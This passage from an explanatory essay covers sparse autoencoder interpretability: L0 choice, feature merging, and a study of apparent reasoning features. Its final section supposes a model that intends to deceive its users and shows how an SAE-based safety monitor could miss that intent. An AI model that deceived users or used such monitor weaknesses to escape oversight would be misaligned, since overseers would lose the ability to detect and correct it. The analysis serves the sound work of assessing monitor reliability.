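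When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This test is hard because 20 active features exceeds the limit of about 12 that *d*/log *n* gives here, but the TopK result with equally common features shows that the features could be found.

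Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose entries had to stay close to random starting directions. At an L0 of 160, one such SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. SAEs constrained this way scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability, detecting known properties and editing facts. Their directions were still partly learned, since up to 36% of each one's squared length could change, and SAEs with completely fixed directions explained only 58% of the variance. Even so, the results show that an SAE can score well on the standard tests without closely matching the model's own features.

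*SynthSAEBench* gives a similar warning about comparing types of SAE. In its artificial data, the type that reconstructed best did not score best on measures of feature quality.

### Looking for a suitable L0

Merging makes entries more alike. If the entries for eggs and flour both contain some of the cookery feature, their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore calculate

*c* = average of |cos(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)|

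where *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the directions of two entries and the average covers all pairs. A value of 0 means that every pair is at right angles. In the 50-feature test, *c* was lowest when L0 was 11, the true value.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 entries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell below about 200, *c* rose sharply. Across more than 100 tests, small groups of entries were also best at detecting known properties of text when L0 was about 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

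The measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best L0. In one layer of Gemma, *c* hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values above 200. In another layer, raising L0 to 750 seemed to make some entries cleaner and others more mixed, so a single limit may be too low for some features and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each entry, worked better at a high L0.

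Chanin (2026) later checked these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that the large collection of detection tests was the most reliable benchmark he examined. Repeating it on the same SAE gave almost the same score. But when he compared similar SAEs using 16 entries per property, which SAE scored best depended on the random seed used in training. So there is fairly good evidence that an L0 of 10 is too low, but only weak evidence that 200 is better than 250.

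The model could also have many more than 200 features active. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 entries for their 50 features, the suitable L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. By the same reasoning, the suitable L0 for an SAE with 32,768 entries covers only the features that it has room for, so it doesn't estimate the total number active in a model that may have millions of features.

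### Assumptions built into each type of SAE

What an SAE can find depends on how it selects entries as well as how many it selects. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out in *Projecting Assumptions* which arrangements of concepts suit each type of SAE. These assumptions about arrangement concern a single activation, unlike the earlier ones about time.

**L1 and JumpReLU SAEs** work best when a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others, because each entry is active on only one side of such a boundary. If two concepts have the values 1 and 5 in the same direction, an entry that is active at 1 will also be active at 5. In a two-dimensional test, these SAEs detected a separable concept perfectly. For a concept that no flat boundary could separate, their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was at most 0.5 out of 1.

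TopK SAEs work best when concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested this using five concepts with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a concept's variance only when *k* was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, so a *k* of 8 was enough only for the smallest concept. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs could activate more latents for the larger concepts.

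The same problem occurred in a small transformer trained on sentences from an invented grammar, where different parts of speech needed different values of *k*. A limit can therefore be too low even when only one concept is present, and it can then cause the misleading switches between entries described in the section on earlier text.

Hindupur and colleagues designed a new SAE that groups activations by distance and can vary the number of entries. It did better in these tests, but most of them used concepts that never occur together, whereas a language model's activation is supposed to contain many concepts at once.

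### Features of the activations and features the model uses

A description of the activations could be perfectly accurate and still divide them into different features from the ones the model uses. Apollo Research gives the example of a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model has two active features for each object. An SAE with four entries can give each kind of object its own entry, so that only one is active for each object. The SAE's description is sparser and reconstructs the activations perfectly, but it has no entry for "blue".

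The activations alone can't show which description is right, because that depends on what later layers do with them. Combined entries aren't always sparser, either. If a scene has three colours and three shapes in every pairing, six entries are active when colours and shapes have separate entries, and nine when each pairing has its own. The authors make this point in the discussion below their post, adding that the model might still use the combined features.

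In a second example, ten neurons together calculate the square of a number. Later layers use only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, the one that contains the answer. An SAE would probably find several other directions that reflect how the neurons do the calculation. It would then find too many active features, whereas with the coloured shapes it would find too few.

One reply in the discussion is that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This is useful evidence and the main support for features like Texas in the Dallas example. But according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a change along some directions can have the intended effect on the output and still give a misleading picture of how the model works. Another suggestion is to repeat the analysis on a model with random weights. If the same features appear, they probably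 come from the data or the method.

### Do SAEs find reasoning features?

A feature's label can also be wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested entries that seemed to represent reasoning. They selected the 100 entries whose activity differed most between written-out solutions and ordinary web text, and repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly using public SAEs.

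Solutions also contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let", so an entry for these words would pass the selection. To check for this, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each entry was most active and inserted a few into web text without reasoning. For example, they added three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced other words with them. They also tried short phrases and tokens preceded by their usual context.

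They measured the effect as

*d* = (average with inserted tokens − average without) / standard deviation

and used the largest effect from any type of insertion. Between 45% and 90% of the entries responded, depending on the combination. This includes small effects, with *d* as low as 0.2. In the main tests, on three models, 23% to 66% of the entries had a large effect, with *d* of at least 0.8.

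The researchers then examined 248 entries that hadn't responded. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each entry detected. It tested each guess by writing text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the entry, and by paraphrasing real reasoning in ways meant to leave the entry inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

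This is strong evidence against labelling an entry "reasoning" just because it is more active on solutions, but weaker evidence that SAEs can't find reasoning features. No entry passed, so the results don't show whether the procedure would accept a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini also had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and the criteria require a single entry to follow reasoning in all its forms. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant information could be spread over many entries.

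### Does a sparse budget favour what is on the page?

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent the word "wait" but miss the reasoning around it. Suppose a cue word has the value 3 in one direction. The content of the reasoning has the same total length but is spread evenly over nine directions, so it has the value 1 in each (√(9 × 1²) = 3). An L1 penalty with λ = 2 reduces every value by 1, which leaves the cue with a value of 2 and the content with 0 in all nine directions.

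Their theorem covers the general case, in which the content varies randomly between texts. The expected amount of that content that survives falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they prove a similar result for TopK. This holds even when the dictionary is perfect.

But the theorem is about information that is spread over many directions, whether or not the model inferred it. In the Dallas example, a few features were enough to represent "Texas", which is an inference. The style of a text might need many directions, even though it is present in the text itself. A low limit on active features would preserve what is in the text better than what the model infers only if inferences tend to be more spread out, weaker or rarer than the words that accompany them.

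An SAE with too few active features may represent facts stated in the text better than facts the model infers. The J-space, which Claude needed for two-step questions, makes up only a small share of the variance, and training an SAE to reduce the total error favours what is large and common, whether or not it matters to the answer. These experiments don't establish such a bias, however, and Ma and colleagues didn't compare different values of L0. A direct test would be to train SAEs on the same layer with L0 at 20, 100 and 300, then compare how well each detects stated and inferred facts.

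### How much can a sparse description still do?

A description can be useful without being complete. On one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin found that five entries per property were enough to detect known properties with 80% accuracy on average. Someone who wants to know whether a text is in French doesn't need a full list of what the model represents, or even a list that divides things up the way the model does. In the discussion of Apollo Research's post, one reader similarly argues that finding "red square" in the coloured shapes example still shows that the model represents red things and squares. The evidence supports using such descriptions to explore a model and suggest hypotheses, but not to make claims about how the model works.

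It is harder to defend the idea that what an SAE leaves out matters little. A few dozen features can account for much of the influence on an output, but the pruning tests described earlier suggest that the model needs more than that to produce it.

Researchers can also choose a higher L0, which the results from *Sparse but Wrong* support. The main drawback is that there is more to read. At an L0 of 200, a 1,000-token document has 200,000 active entries, compared with 20,000 at an L0 of 20. Google DeepMind's tests did not find that single entries become harder to interpret at a higher L0. Raising L0 reduces one cause of merging, but Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE with the right L0 can still miss most features.

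### What this means for a safety monitor

Suppose a company uses an SAE to watch for signs that a model intends to deceive its users, and no entry for deception is active. The model could still represent that intention for several reasons:

- The SAE may have no entry for it. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, SAEs mostly missed rare features, and an intention to deceive is presumably rare in the text used to train an SAE.
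- Stronger features may have used up the budget at that token.
- The SAE may have merged the feature into an entry with a different label.
- The entry labelled "deception" may respond to words about deception, which a deceptive model has no need to write.

An SAE entry can match a feature's direction and still fail to activate when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on artificial data. Among entries that closely matched a feature's direction, 9% were never active when the feature was present in a well-trained SAE, and as many as 77% in a degraded one.

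An inactive entry is strong evidence of absence only if the entry is usually active when it should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model intends to deceive, and the entry for deceptive intent is active only when it does. If the entry is active in 95% of those cases, finding it inactive lowers the chance to about 0.6% (0.005/0.905). If it is active in only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 8% (0.08/0.98).

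A company can estimate this rate by testing the monitor on models deliberately trained to deceive. But the rate may be lower for kinds of deception that the tests didn't include, so an inactive entry is weak evidence that a model doesn't intend to deceive.
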